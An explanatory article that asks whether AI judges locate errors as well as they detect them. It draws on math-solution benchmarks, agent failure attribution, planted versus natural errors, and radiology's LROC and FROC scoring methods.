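# Can AI judges locate errors as well as they detect them?

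## What it means to detect an error and to locate it

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of a person or another model. The output may be a proof, a translation, a summary, a program or the log of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that they have not settled on one definition. In the review's definition, the judge takes an item and some criteria and returns an evaluation result, optionally with an explanation.

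AI judges already grade answers, help train other models, review code and check agents. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 real high-school exam answers and compared the marks with those of experts. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how judges' scores can serve as rewards in training and can filter training data. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's AI reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and that over 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every proposed change. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer as one layer of the company's internal monitoring.

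### Verdict, location, explanation, correction

People ask a judge for four things: a verdict on whether the output contains an error (detection), the location of the error (localization), an explanation of what is wrong, and a correction.

Benchmarks divide detecting and locating errors into different tasks. *ReFACT* (2025), which covers plausible but false scientific statements, has separate tasks for judging whether a statement is false, marking the false words and correcting them. *AR-BENCH* (2026), which covers court judgments, moves from detecting errors to classifying them and then correcting them. It has no separate task for location, which is involved only because a local correction has to be made at a particular place in the text.

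An invented example shows how the four come apart. A theatre sells 120 tickets, at 15 dollars for adults and 9 dollars for children, and takes 1,560 dollars. How many child tickets did it sell, and how much did they bring in? A model answers in ten steps:

1. Call the number of adult tickets *a*. The number of child tickets is then 120 − *a*.
2. The takings give 15*a* + 9(120 − *a*) = 1,560.
3. 9 × 120 = 1,080.
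4. So 15*a* + 1,080 + 9*a* = 1,560.
5. Collecting terms, 24*a* + 1,080 = 1,560.
6. So 24*a* = 480.
7. So *a* = 20.
8. The number of child tickets is 120 − 20 = 100.
9. They brought in 100 × 9 = 900 dollars.
10. The theatre sold 100 child tickets for 900 dollars.

Step 4 has the wrong sign and should read −9*a*. The right answer is 40 child tickets and 360 dollars. Steps 5 to 10 contain false numbers, but each follows correctly from the steps before it, which is why the task in benchmarks of this kind is to find the first wrong step.

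Suppose a judge solves the problem itself, gets 40, sees 100 in the last line and calls the solution flawed. That verdict is correct, but the judge could have reached it without reading the first nine steps. Asked where the error is, it might name step 8, where a number of child tickets that differs from its own first appears. It would then have detected the error but failed to locate it. A second judge might name the right step, step 4, but for the wrong reason, claiming that 9 × 120 is not 1,080. A third might spot the sign error and correctly rewrite the equation as 6*a* = 480, but then conclude that *a* is 90 instead of 80.

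A judge can also locate an error without detecting it. If it is reluctant to call anything wrong, it may accept the solution as correct, yet pick out step 4 when told that there is an error. Or it may point to step 4 even in a corrected copy with the minus sign in place, in which case it has found where an error is likely but can't tell whether the step is correct. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) looks for this pattern by giving models medical notes in pairs, one with an error and one without.

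In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) read a sample of judges' explanations by hand and found that the open-source models of the time often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts.

The detection-localization gap is how much better a judge detects errors than locates them in the same material. Its size is meaningful only once the measure is specified, partly because a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than which of ten steps is wrong.

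### Units of location

The unit used to locate an error depends on the material. In a translation it is usually a span, a continuous stretch of text that may be a single word. In medical notes it is often a sentence, and in mathematics it is a step, one numbered unit of the solution. Code reviewers point to a line or a range of lines. GitHub moved its reviewer's comments from single lines to ranges so that developers could see more easily what a comment referred to. In an agent's log the unit is one action, and when several agents work together, the judge may also have to name the agent responsible.

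The unit used to report an error's location affects how often the answer fails, as well as how precise it is. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares models that answer with a step number and models that quote the exact wrong text, which a program then looks up in the original. The quoted answers failed in 26.9% of cases and the step numbers in 0.8%, so some apparent failures to locate an error may be failures to quote it exactly.

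Some errors have no obvious location. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, finds that a stalled action is easiest to detect when the judge looks at a single step, while an answer's drift off topic may only be visible in the whole response. If an agent fails because it never made a necessary change to a database, there is no wrong action to point to, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) instead uses the point where the agent gave up. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. In such cases, the error's location depends partly on a convention, and a judge can score lower for following a different one.

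### How the true location becomes known

To score a location, a benchmark needs the right answer, and the oldest way to get one is to ask experts. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, for which three experts went through 184 failures of multi-agent systems and recorded the responsible agent, the step and the reason for each. This took them about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels, and the three did not always agree on the doubtful ones until they discussed them. Kamoi and colleagues needed about six minutes per item for labels that give a verdict, an error category and an explanation, but not the error's position. Their texts were much shorter than agent logs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

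The experts were looking for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive step. A step in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once that step's action was replaced with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label. This definition describes an experiment, but people mostly apply it by reading the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives the example of AgentLocate, which adopts the same definition but has a judge reason about the log without rerunning anything.

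Replay does run the experiment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a simulated retailer's back office to its exact state before the chosen step, put in the replacement action that a judge has proposed, and let the original agent carry on. They do this five times. They then do the same with the agent's own original action as a placebo, and subtract:

repair score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

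The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try without help. The score doesn't depend on any annotator's opinion. However, the method needs an environment that a program can restore perfectly, and it rewards any step at which the run could still be saved, even if the first error occurred at a different step.

The easiest way to get an error whose location is known is to plant one in a sound output. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro was built by injecting one error into a successful agent run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, which gave 12,326 labelled failures. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract a scientific paper's central claims and rewrite passages to undermine one of them. The edited passage may not be the only right answer. For example, a change to an algorithm's stated objective can make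 a remark about its running time false several pages later, so the pipeline also collects the other passages that the change affects.

### Natural and planted errors

A natural error is one that a person or a model made without being told to. Planted errors are useful because they are easy to produce and their exact positions are known. Kamoi and colleagues object that planted errors cannot test error detection under realistic conditions, and later work gives this objection some support.

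The clearest evidence comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). Xu and Gao took 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro and trained a simple word-based classifier that processes each step in isolation, so it cannot check, for instance, whether the agent ever found a book it claims to be holding. The classifier still picked the step with the planted error in all 311 runs. In 310 of them, that step could also be identified without reading the text, because the agent's recorded reasoning stopped there, a side effect of how the builders had resumed the run.

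AFTraj, a second benchmark in the same audit, contains both planted and natural errors. A classifier that reads only the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, reading everything up to that point, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the classifier's 45.7-point drop may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the test was planted and most of the natural failures came from agentic tasks. On agentic tasks alone, the drop is 12.5 points, and the sample is too small to rule out no drop at all.

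Errors planted in prose can also look out of place. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted contradictions into 257 AI papers. Human raters checked 50 of them and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. All the AI review systems in the study did worse on real mistakes from withdrawn papers than on the planted ones. However, the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine-learning papers, and their authors' notes on what went wrong were sometimes vague.

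Planted errors are not necessarily easier to find, because researchers can filter out the easy ones. Xi and colleagues removed any error that the model could find again after inserting it, along with others that looked too easy. Only 39% of the errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those inserted by GPT 5 remained. A score on such a set depends heavily on how strict the filter was.

An error can look realistic and still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators examined 196 faulty programs that a model had written to imitate students. They took 83.7% of them for human work and rated them as more plausible than real students' programs. The imitations mostly had clean, single-purpose bugs, whereas over a quarter of the real students' programs had faults that fitted none of the main categories. Mao and colleagues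 found a related difference in grading. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the expert's mark to 67.6% of model-written solutions but to only 37.7% of students' answers to the same problems.

### Why the location matters

A person told only that an output contains an error has to reread all of it, while a person told that step 4 is wrong has just two lines to compare. Xi and colleagues have this use in mind for peer review, where a model highlights suspect passages and a human expert checks them. An overall review score may not show where the problems are. Locating errors saves more rereading when the output is longer, and it matters most for people who supervise systems whose work they could not easily check unaided.

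Knowing where an error is also helps to correct it, though perhaps less than one would expect. *MMErroR* (2026) gave vision-language models, which handle both images and text, 200 problems together with faulty reasoning. The faulty reasoning alone barely helped them reach the right answer. Marking the wrong step helped modestly but consistently, and naming the type of error helped more.

Finally, the location a judge gives is evidence about its verdict. The judge that solved the theatre problem for itself and the judge that noticed the sign both call the solution flawed, and only the locations they give show that one of them has found the flaw. This evidence is not conclusive, as the classifier that found all 311 planted steps shows, but when a verdict comes with the wrong location, readers have good reason to doubt that the judge understood the problem.

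When a judge correctly calls an output flawed, how often does it also locate the error correctly, and does this depend on whether the output is a proof, a translation, a factual text, a program or an agent's log?

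## Comparing detection scores with localization scores

We can answer this question with the conditional localization rate, which is the share of flawed outputs flagged by a judge where it also named the right place. Many benchmarks instead report one overall score for verdicts and another for locations. The difference between those scores depends not only on the judge's ability to detect and locate errors, but also on how many outputs were flawed, how many places the judge had to choose from and how strictly the benchmark matches locations.

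### Scores for verdicts and steps

Suppose a benchmark consists of solutions in numbered steps, and the judge answers either "sound" or with the number of the first wrong step. Binary accuracy is the share of solutions that the judge correctly calls sound or flawed, with any step number counting as "flawed". Exact accuracy is the share where the judge says "sound" rightly or names the right first wrong step. An answer that counts as correct for binary accuracy but not for exact accuracy can only be of one kind: the solution is flawed, the judge flagged it, and the step is wrong. So

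binary accuracy − exact accuracy = (solutions flawed, flagged and blamed on the wrong step) ÷ (all solutions)

In *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged 350 olympiad proofs and scored 88.29% on detecting errors and 72.29% on locating them. It identified the wrong step in 56 proofs that it had correctly flagged.

The gap between binary and exact accuracy depends on the share of flawed solutions, because both scores are averaged over all solutions, including the sound ones. Suppose a judge flags 80% of flawed solutions, names the right step in 75% of those, and accepts 90% of sound solutions. If half the solutions are flawed, its binary accuracy is 85% and its exact accuracy is 75%, a gap of ten points. If 90% are flawed, the scores are 81% and 63%, a gap of 18 points. If 10% are flawed, they are 89% and 87%, a gap of two points. The conditional localization rate is 75%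 in all three cases.

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix by averaging the accuracies on sound and flawed solutions. For the imaginary judge, it gives a gap of ten points on any mix. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is zero if either of them is zero. The harmonic mean is useful because a judge that accepts every solution locates no errors but still gets a balanced accuracy of 50% for localization. A judge that tossed a coin for the verdict and then picked one of ten steps at random would get only 27.5%.

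### What guessing earns

A coin toss gets half of all verdicts right. A random choice among *n* steps finds the flawed one with probability 1/*n*, or 10% for the ten-step theatre solution. A judge with no ability at all therefore shows a gap of 40 points. The usual remedy is to rescale each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect judge earns 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

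The chance level is hard to choose. Errors are rarely spread evenly over the steps, so a judge can beat 1/*n* without reading them by guessing a common position. If a third of a benchmark's errors are in step 4, always naming step 4 scores 33%. The best score available without using the content, called a content-blind baseline, is a fairer zero point than 1/*n*. Fixed positional rules can do well on some agent logs, and an extreme case is the planted errors that Xu and Gao could find from a break in the recorded reasoning. Detection has content-blind baselines too, since calling everything flawed scores 90% on a set that is 90% flawed.

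Some benchmarks accept near misses. A tolerance window of one step, for instance, counts an answer of 3 or 5 as correct when the error is in step 4. This is reasonable where the boundary between steps is arbitrary, but it also raises the expected score of random guessing, from 10% to 28% if there are ten steps and errors are spread evenly.

### A judge with a single source of suspicion

Correcting for chance doesn't tell us how large a gap between detection and localization scores to expect from a judge that has no particular weakness at locating errors. Vision researchers have worked out an answer. *Detection of noisy visual targets* (Swensson and Judy, 1981) describes an observer who looks for a faint spot that may appear in any of several places in a noisy image. The observer's impression of each place is partly noise, and the observer uses only the place that looks most like a target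 to decide both whether a target is present and where it is.

The same model fits a judge reading a solution of *n* steps. Each step gets a suspicion score drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for a sound step and *d′* for the flawed one, so *d′* measures how much the flaw stands out. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the judge calls the solution flawed and names the step with that score. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2020) write the rule this way in *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks*, where the maximum determines the verdict and its position gives the location.

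Let *p*(*m*) be the chance that the flawed step outscores *m* − 1 sound ones:

*p*(*m*) = ∫ φ(*x* − *d′*) Φ(*x*)^(*m*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a sound step scores below *x*. If the judge must name a step in every flawed solution, it picks the flawed step with probability *p*(*n*).

For detection, a convenient measure is the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a flawed solution gets a higher top score than a sound one when the judge sees one of each. The two solutions together have 2*n* steps, only one of them flawed. With probability *p*(2*n*), the flawed step has the highest score of all, and the judge ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise one of the 2*n* − 1 sound steps comes top, each with equal probability. Of these, *n* − 1 belong to the flawed solution, and if one of them comes top the judge still ranks the pair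 correctly, by luck. Adding the two cases gives

AUC = *p*(2*n*) + (1 − *p*(2*n*)) × (*n* − 1) ÷ (2*n* − 1)

With ten steps and *d′* = 2, *p*(10) is 0.674 and *p*(20) is 0.558. The AUC is then 0.558 + 0.442 × 9/19 = 0.767. Detection looks better than localization by about nine points, although both answers come from the same score. After correction for chance, the order reverses:

| Steps (*d′* = 2) | Localization | Detection (AUC) | Localization, corrected | Detection, corrected |
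|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.735 | 0.637 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.767 | 0.637 | 0.535 |
| 20 | 0.558 | 0.717 | 0.535 | 0.435 |

The corrected detection score in each row equals the corrected localization score in the next. Some algebra shows that this is exact, because in this model detecting a flaw among *n* steps is as hard as locating one among 2*n*. To locate the flaw, the judge only has to tell the flawed step from the other steps of the same solution, while detecting it also requires telling it from the most suspicious step of a sound solution. The corrected localization score is therefore higher than the corrected detection score for any number of steps above one and any positive *d′*.

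A cruder model assumes that the judge either sees the flaw clearly or sees nothing and guesses. Both scores, once corrected for guessing, then equal the share of flaws the judge sees, so the corrected gap is zero. Detection scores don't stay above localization scores after correction in either model, so a raw gap alone is weak evidence that locating errors is especially hard for a judge.

The model also shows that a more cautious judge can have a higher conditional localization rate without being better at finding errors. With ten steps, *d′* = 2 and equally many sound and flawed solutions, a threshold of about 1.9 gives the best binary accuracy, roughly 70%. At that threshold the judge flags 65% of flawed solutions and names the right step in 78% of those. If it had to name a step in every flawed solution, it would be right in only 67%. The rate is higher for flagged solutions because they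 are mostly the ones where the flaw stands out. Comparing two judges by this rate is therefore fair only if they flag similar shares of the flawed outputs.

### Testing the model on people

Swensson and Judy tested their model with 80 images of a grainy ring, half of which had a dark spot at one of eight positions. In one task, the observers knew where any spot would be and rated how likely it was that the image contained one. This gave an estimate of *d′* for each person, from which the model predicted how well they would do when the spot could be in several places. Averaged over five observers, the results were:

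| Possible positions | Located correctly | Predicted from *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 52.6% | 60.5% |

The model's predictions were close for two and four positions. With eight, people located the spot less often than the model predicted, and Swensson and Judy could reject an exact fit. They had few observers and only 40 images with a spot, but the model is a usable standard for how much localization accuracy should fall as the number of positions grows.

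### What can explain a gap that remains

The imaginary judge from earlier flags 80 of every 100 flawed solutions, names the wrong step in 20 of those 80, and flags 10% of sound solutions. A judge with the same flagging rates that either saw the flaw or guessed among ten steps would name the wrong step in about 2 of the 100 flawed solutions. Under the signal-detection model, it would do so in about 3. Most of the imaginary judge's 20 wrong locations therefore need another explanation.

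One possible reason detection scores are higher than localization scores is that judges use evidence that isn't tied to any step, such as the answer of 40 child tickets that a judge gets by solving the theatre problem itself. This evidence helps the judge decide whether a solution contains an error, but the judge still has to guess where the error is.

An error can also make later steps look wrong. *Measuring detection and localization performance*, which sets out a similar model for reading images, assumes that a target doesn't change how suspicious anything else looks. This is plausible for a spot on a ring, but in a chain of reasoning a wrong sign produces false numbers in the steps that follow. Those numbers give the judge more chances to notice that something is wrong and more incorrect steps to name. They point to particular steps, but not to the one in the answer key.

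A judge might also add up slight suspicions from many steps instead of relying on the most suspicious one (the maximum rule). Under the model's assumptions, this could explain only a small gap. Swensson and Judy cite a 1967 result of Nolte and Jaarsma that, for independent scores with equal spread, the maximum rule detects almost as well as the best possible rule. A disputed label or an answer in the wrong format can also lower the localization score without changing the verdict. A gap that remains after correction is a reason to look for evidence not tied to the wrong step, but the labels and answer formats need checking first.

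### How radiology scores both answers together

Radiologists, like AI judges, have to both detect and locate problems, since a surgeon needs to know whether there is a tumour and where it is. The standard method for scoring detection alone is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The radiologist rates how likely each image is to show disease. The analyst then moves a threshold through the ratings and, at each setting, plots the share of diseased cases above it against the share of healthy cases above it. The AUC is the area under this curve.

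The online book chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search* explains that when a score ignores location, a reader who mistakes normal tissue for a tumour in a diseased patient gets the same credit as one who finds the tumour. Experts presumably get more of their credit by finding the tumour, so ignoring location makes them harder to tell apart from novices. A study therefore needs more readers and cases to show a difference.

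The localization ROC, or LROC, requires a rating and a mark at the single most suspicious place. A diseased case above the threshold counts as a success only if the mark is also within an acceptable range of the true location (Lin and Gifford, 2026, *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*). The LROC curve cannot rise above the ordinary ROC curve. At its right-hand end, where the threshold is so low that every case is flagged, its height is the share of diseased cases with a correct mark.

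Zhou and colleagues use the area under the LROC curve as a single score for both tasks. In the signal-detection model above, this area is *p*(2*n*), the first term in the formula for the AUC. For ten steps and *d′* = 2, the LROC area is 0.558 and the AUC is 0.767. The difference of 0.209, more than a quarter of the judge's correct rankings, comes from pairs it ranked correctly because a sound step happened to look worst. Chance level for an LROC area is 1/(2*n*), here 0.05, instead of 1/2, so 0.558 is much further above chance than the same AUC would be.

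Benchmarks for AI judges could copy two features of LROC. First, it requires a mark on every image, even when the reader sees nothing suspicious, which avoids the selection problem of the conditional localization rate. Second, it allows a more direct test than correcting for chance. Starr and colleagues showed in 1975 that if the same maximum determines both answers and the locations are independent, the ROC curve alone determines the expected localization curve. Swensson and Judy use this result, and a shortfall from the expected curve shows how much worse the reader is at locating than at detecting. An AI judge would need to give a graded confidence for each output, because a single yes-or-no verdict gives only one point on the curve.

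LROC allows one mark per image, which suits the task of finding the first wrong step. A code reviewer or an essay marker may find several errors or none, and the free-response ROC, or FROC, covers this case. The reader marks as many places as seem suspicious and rates each one. For every threshold, the analyst computes two quantities:

lesion localization fraction = marks on real lesions ÷ all lesions

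non-lesion localization fraction = marks elsewhere ÷ all images

The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the fraction of lesions correctly marked against the average number of false marks per image. That average can exceed 1 because a reader may make several false marks on one image.

*The FROC paradigm and visual search* illustrates the methods with a drawing of a mammogram that has two lesions. The reader notices one lesion, misses the other and is suspicious of two patches of normal tissue. Under ROC, the reader just gives the image the highest rating. Under LROC, they also mark the lesion they noticed, which counts as a correct localization. Under FROC, they mark that lesion with high confidence and one normal patch with low confidence, which gives one of two lesions found and one false mark. In a fourth method, the image is divided into regions and the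 reader rates each one. The closest counterpart to this method among AI judges is the process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution.

LROC and FROC also need a rule for how close a mark must be to a lesion to count. The chapter suggests that for a round lesion 10 mm across, a mark within 10 mm of its centre should count, but it warns against applying any such rule rigidly, because the right distance depends on what the surgeon needs to know.

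### Radiologists who detected without locating

A dispute about mammograms shows how much depends on these choices. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could tell better than chance whether it was abnormal, but could not mark the abnormality better than chance. They concluded that a first glance gives a general sense that something is abnormal, but not where it is. If they are right, this is a clear case of evidence that isn't tied to a location.

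In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. The readers said whether there was a mass and then clicked on its position. The researchers scored the clicks only where the reader had correctly reported a mass, so their measure is a conditional localization rate. They set the chance level at 4.4%, the average share of the breast that the mass covered.

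In dense breasts, where a mass is hard to see, readers who had a quarter of a second to look clicked on the mass in 10.8% of the cases they had detected, which is low but above chance. Many of the other clicks were close to the mass. When Carrigan and colleagues allowed a margin of 27 mm, the rate rose to 20.4%, while the rate expected by chance rose only to 9.1%. Correcting for chance gives about 7% without the margin and 12% with it. Counting only exact clicks therefore understated how much the readers knew about where the mass was.

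They then estimated how often lucky guesses would make a reader seem to detect a mass without locating it, even if the reader never truly did so. In dense breasts, readers seemed to do this no more often than estimated. In less dense breasts, they may have done it slightly more often, but imprecise clicks and misleading normal tissue could explain the difference. On one image, three readers clicked on the same harmless feature, so they probably based their correct verdicts on the wrong evidence.

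This doesn't settle the dispute. The earlier images included tissue distortions without a distinct mass, which may have no single place to click on. In one of the earlier experiments, readers could also detect signs of disease from the patient's other breast, which had no visible abnormality. That is hard to explain without some general signal.

### Where a wrong span begins and ends

In running text there are no numbered steps, and a judge has to decide where the error begins and ends. Suppose a summary says that a bridge opened "in March 1932", when it really opened in June 1934. One annotator marks the whole phrase and another only the year. Exact span F1 gives credit only if the judge's span has the same boundaries as the reference. Character F1 is more lenient. It combines precision, the share of the characters marked by the judge that are also in the reference, with recall, the share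 of the reference characters that the judge marked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters that both markings include by the number that at least one includes. All three measures treat spans that are too short the same way as spans that are too long.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose a measure that does not. In their Span Coverage F1, precision is the share of the judge's spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one of the judge's. The idea is that a reference may mark a whole region as unsupported, and a judge that picks out the false word within it has found the error. For the bridge, the measures give:

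| Measure | Judge marks "1932", reference is "in March 1932" | Judge marks "in March 1932", reference is "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IoU | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

People often disagree about how much text to mark. Belikova and Rykov studied Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps several annotators' markings of the same model outputs. Among pairs of annotators who both marked something but did not agree exactly, 22.3% marked the same number of spans, with one person's marking nested inside the other's.

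They also scored each annotator as if that person were the judge, using the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked as the reference. The annotators averaged 0.288 on exact span F1, 0.561 on IoU and 0.653 on character F1. An AI judge with an exact span F1 of 0.3 on this material would thus be about as good as a person by that measure, even though that score looks low. When the same markings were scored against every character that any of the other annotators had marked, exact span F1 fell to 0.071 and Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750.

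Span Coverage F1 is easy to exploit. In a stress test, marking a single character inside every reference span scored a perfect 1.000, while the IoU was 0.031. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a measure of overlap. Marking the whole text, regardless of content, gives a baseline Character F1 of 0.18 when a tenth of the characters are wrong.

Span scores also depend on the size of the unit. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, named entities or sentences. Translation research has its own versions of these measures. Span scores from different benchmarks can be compared only if they use the same unit and matching rule.

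## Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution

The task in mathematics benchmarks is usually to find the first wrong step of a solution, if there is one. A language model gives the step's number, often after reasoning through the solution. A process reward model only scores each step, so a program has to turn the scores into an answer, usually by naming the first step that scores below a threshold. Suppose the first three steps of the theatre solution score 0.9 each, step 4 scores 0.6 and step 5 scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 gives step 5 as the answer, 0.7 gives step 4, which is correct, and 0.95 gives step 1. The threshold therefore affects where the model places an error as well as whether it reports one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. When Wang and colleagues tuned the threshold for three public reward models on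 the same 400 grade-school solutions, they got 0.34, 0.50 and 0.90, so the same score can mean different things in different models.

### BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2. The solutions cover five artificial tasks that need no expertise, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right answer for only 53% of the solutions.

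It reached that score when the researchers asked about one step at a time, but scored 40% when they asked for the location in a single question. The difference was larger for GPT-4-Turbo on logic puzzles, where asking step by step raised accuracy from 21% to 75%. However, every extra question is another chance for a false alarm, and the models accepted considerably fewer sound solutions when they had to judge each step.

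Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the first error was, had it write a different step there and let it finish the solution. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the phrase "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result.

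The experiment is also weak evidence that models detect errors better than they locate them, because the models did poorly at detection too. When Tyen and colleagues used the same responses to predict whether the final answer was wrong, many models did worse than a rule that always predicts "wrong". *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the test with models trained to reason at length and finds that they locate the errors better than the earlier models did.

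Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved the test to real mathematics in *ProcessBench*, which contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiads. At least three experts with a reference solution marked the first error, if any, in each. If they disagreed, more experts joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Among the remaining solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones, where they also had to agree on the step. The benchmark therefore contains the errors that people find easier to locate, so a judge's score on it may overstate how well it locates errors.

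ProcessBench also shows that checking only the final answer can miss wrong steps. On the hardest problems, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers would accept all of these flawed solutions.

The main score is the harmonic mean of the exact accuracies on sound and flawed solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The process reward models published by other groups scored between 27 and 42. Developers of many such models label each training step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this method contributes to the low scores. The label is misleading when a wrong step still leads to a right answer. A reward model that Zheng's group trained on human labels scored 56.5.

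### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues made the test much harder. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts then graded all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

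The benchmark has three tasks: label every step as right or wrong, judge the whole solution, and name the first wrong step. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% for judging whole solutions and 70.6% for naming the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 85.7% and 52.5%.

These scores come from different prompts. Pandit and colleagues derived the verdict from the judge's step labels, calling a solution flawed if the judge had marked any step as wrong. For the first error, they used a separate prompt that asked only for a step number. When they instead took the first error from the step labels, GPT-5's score rose to 76.7% and Gemini's to 66.1%. The gap between the two tasks fell from 19 to 13 points for GPT-5 and from 33 to 20 for Gemini.

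The published scores also contain enough information to work out the conditional localization rate. Pandit and colleagues report both the balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean, which together determine the accuracies on sound and flawed solutions. The results fit a set of 42 sound and 158 flawed solutions. With verdicts and locations both taken from the step labels, they are:

| Judge | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions flagged | Flawed solutions flagged at the right step | Conditional localization rate |
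|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 81% | 83% | 52% | 63% |
| o3 | 90% | 76% | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% | 41% |

GPT-5 flagged a step other than the first wrong one in 26% of the flawed solutions. The solutions average about nine steps, and under the signal-detection model, a judge that flagged sound and flawed solutions at the same rates as GPT-5 would do this less than 5% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that the experts also marked as wrong any later steps that depended on an earlier mistake, so a judge can flag a wrong step without finding the first one.

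The same calculation shows that Gemini scored low on the separate prompt, which asked only for a step number, because it raised more false alarms. It accepted only 22 of the 42 sound solutions, compared with 34 with step labels. It located 83 of the 158 errors, slightly more than the 81 it located with step labels.

### Verifier strictness

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide a judge's mistakes into accepting a flawed solution, rejecting a sound one, and placing the error in a flawed solution at the wrong step. Strictness is their term for how readily a judge rejects solutions in general. A stricter judge misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms.

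A judge's strictness can also affect which step it marks as the first error. A judge that is too strict may flag a harmless step before the error, while one that is too lenient may miss the error and flag one of its consequences instead. The three thresholds for the theatre solution had these effects.

Many judges are far too lenient on hard problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same measure in Hard2Verify, where it located about 2 of the 158 errors while accepting nearly every sound solution. Pandit and colleagues observe that the weakest judges are roughly the models worst at solving hard problems, so a judge may need some ability to solve a problem before it can check a solution. The relationship is loose, though. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that frontier models miss critical errors in advanced proofs, and that models' relative strengths differ between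 checking proofs and writing them.

Zhou and colleagues looked inside their judge, Qwen3-8B, for the source of strictness. The judge writes one paragraph about each step, and in the failures they read, that paragraph often seemed to justify a decision the model had already made. In one failure, the solution wrongly simplified *x* − 16 + 100 − 25 to *x* + 44, and the judge repeated the result without recalculating it.

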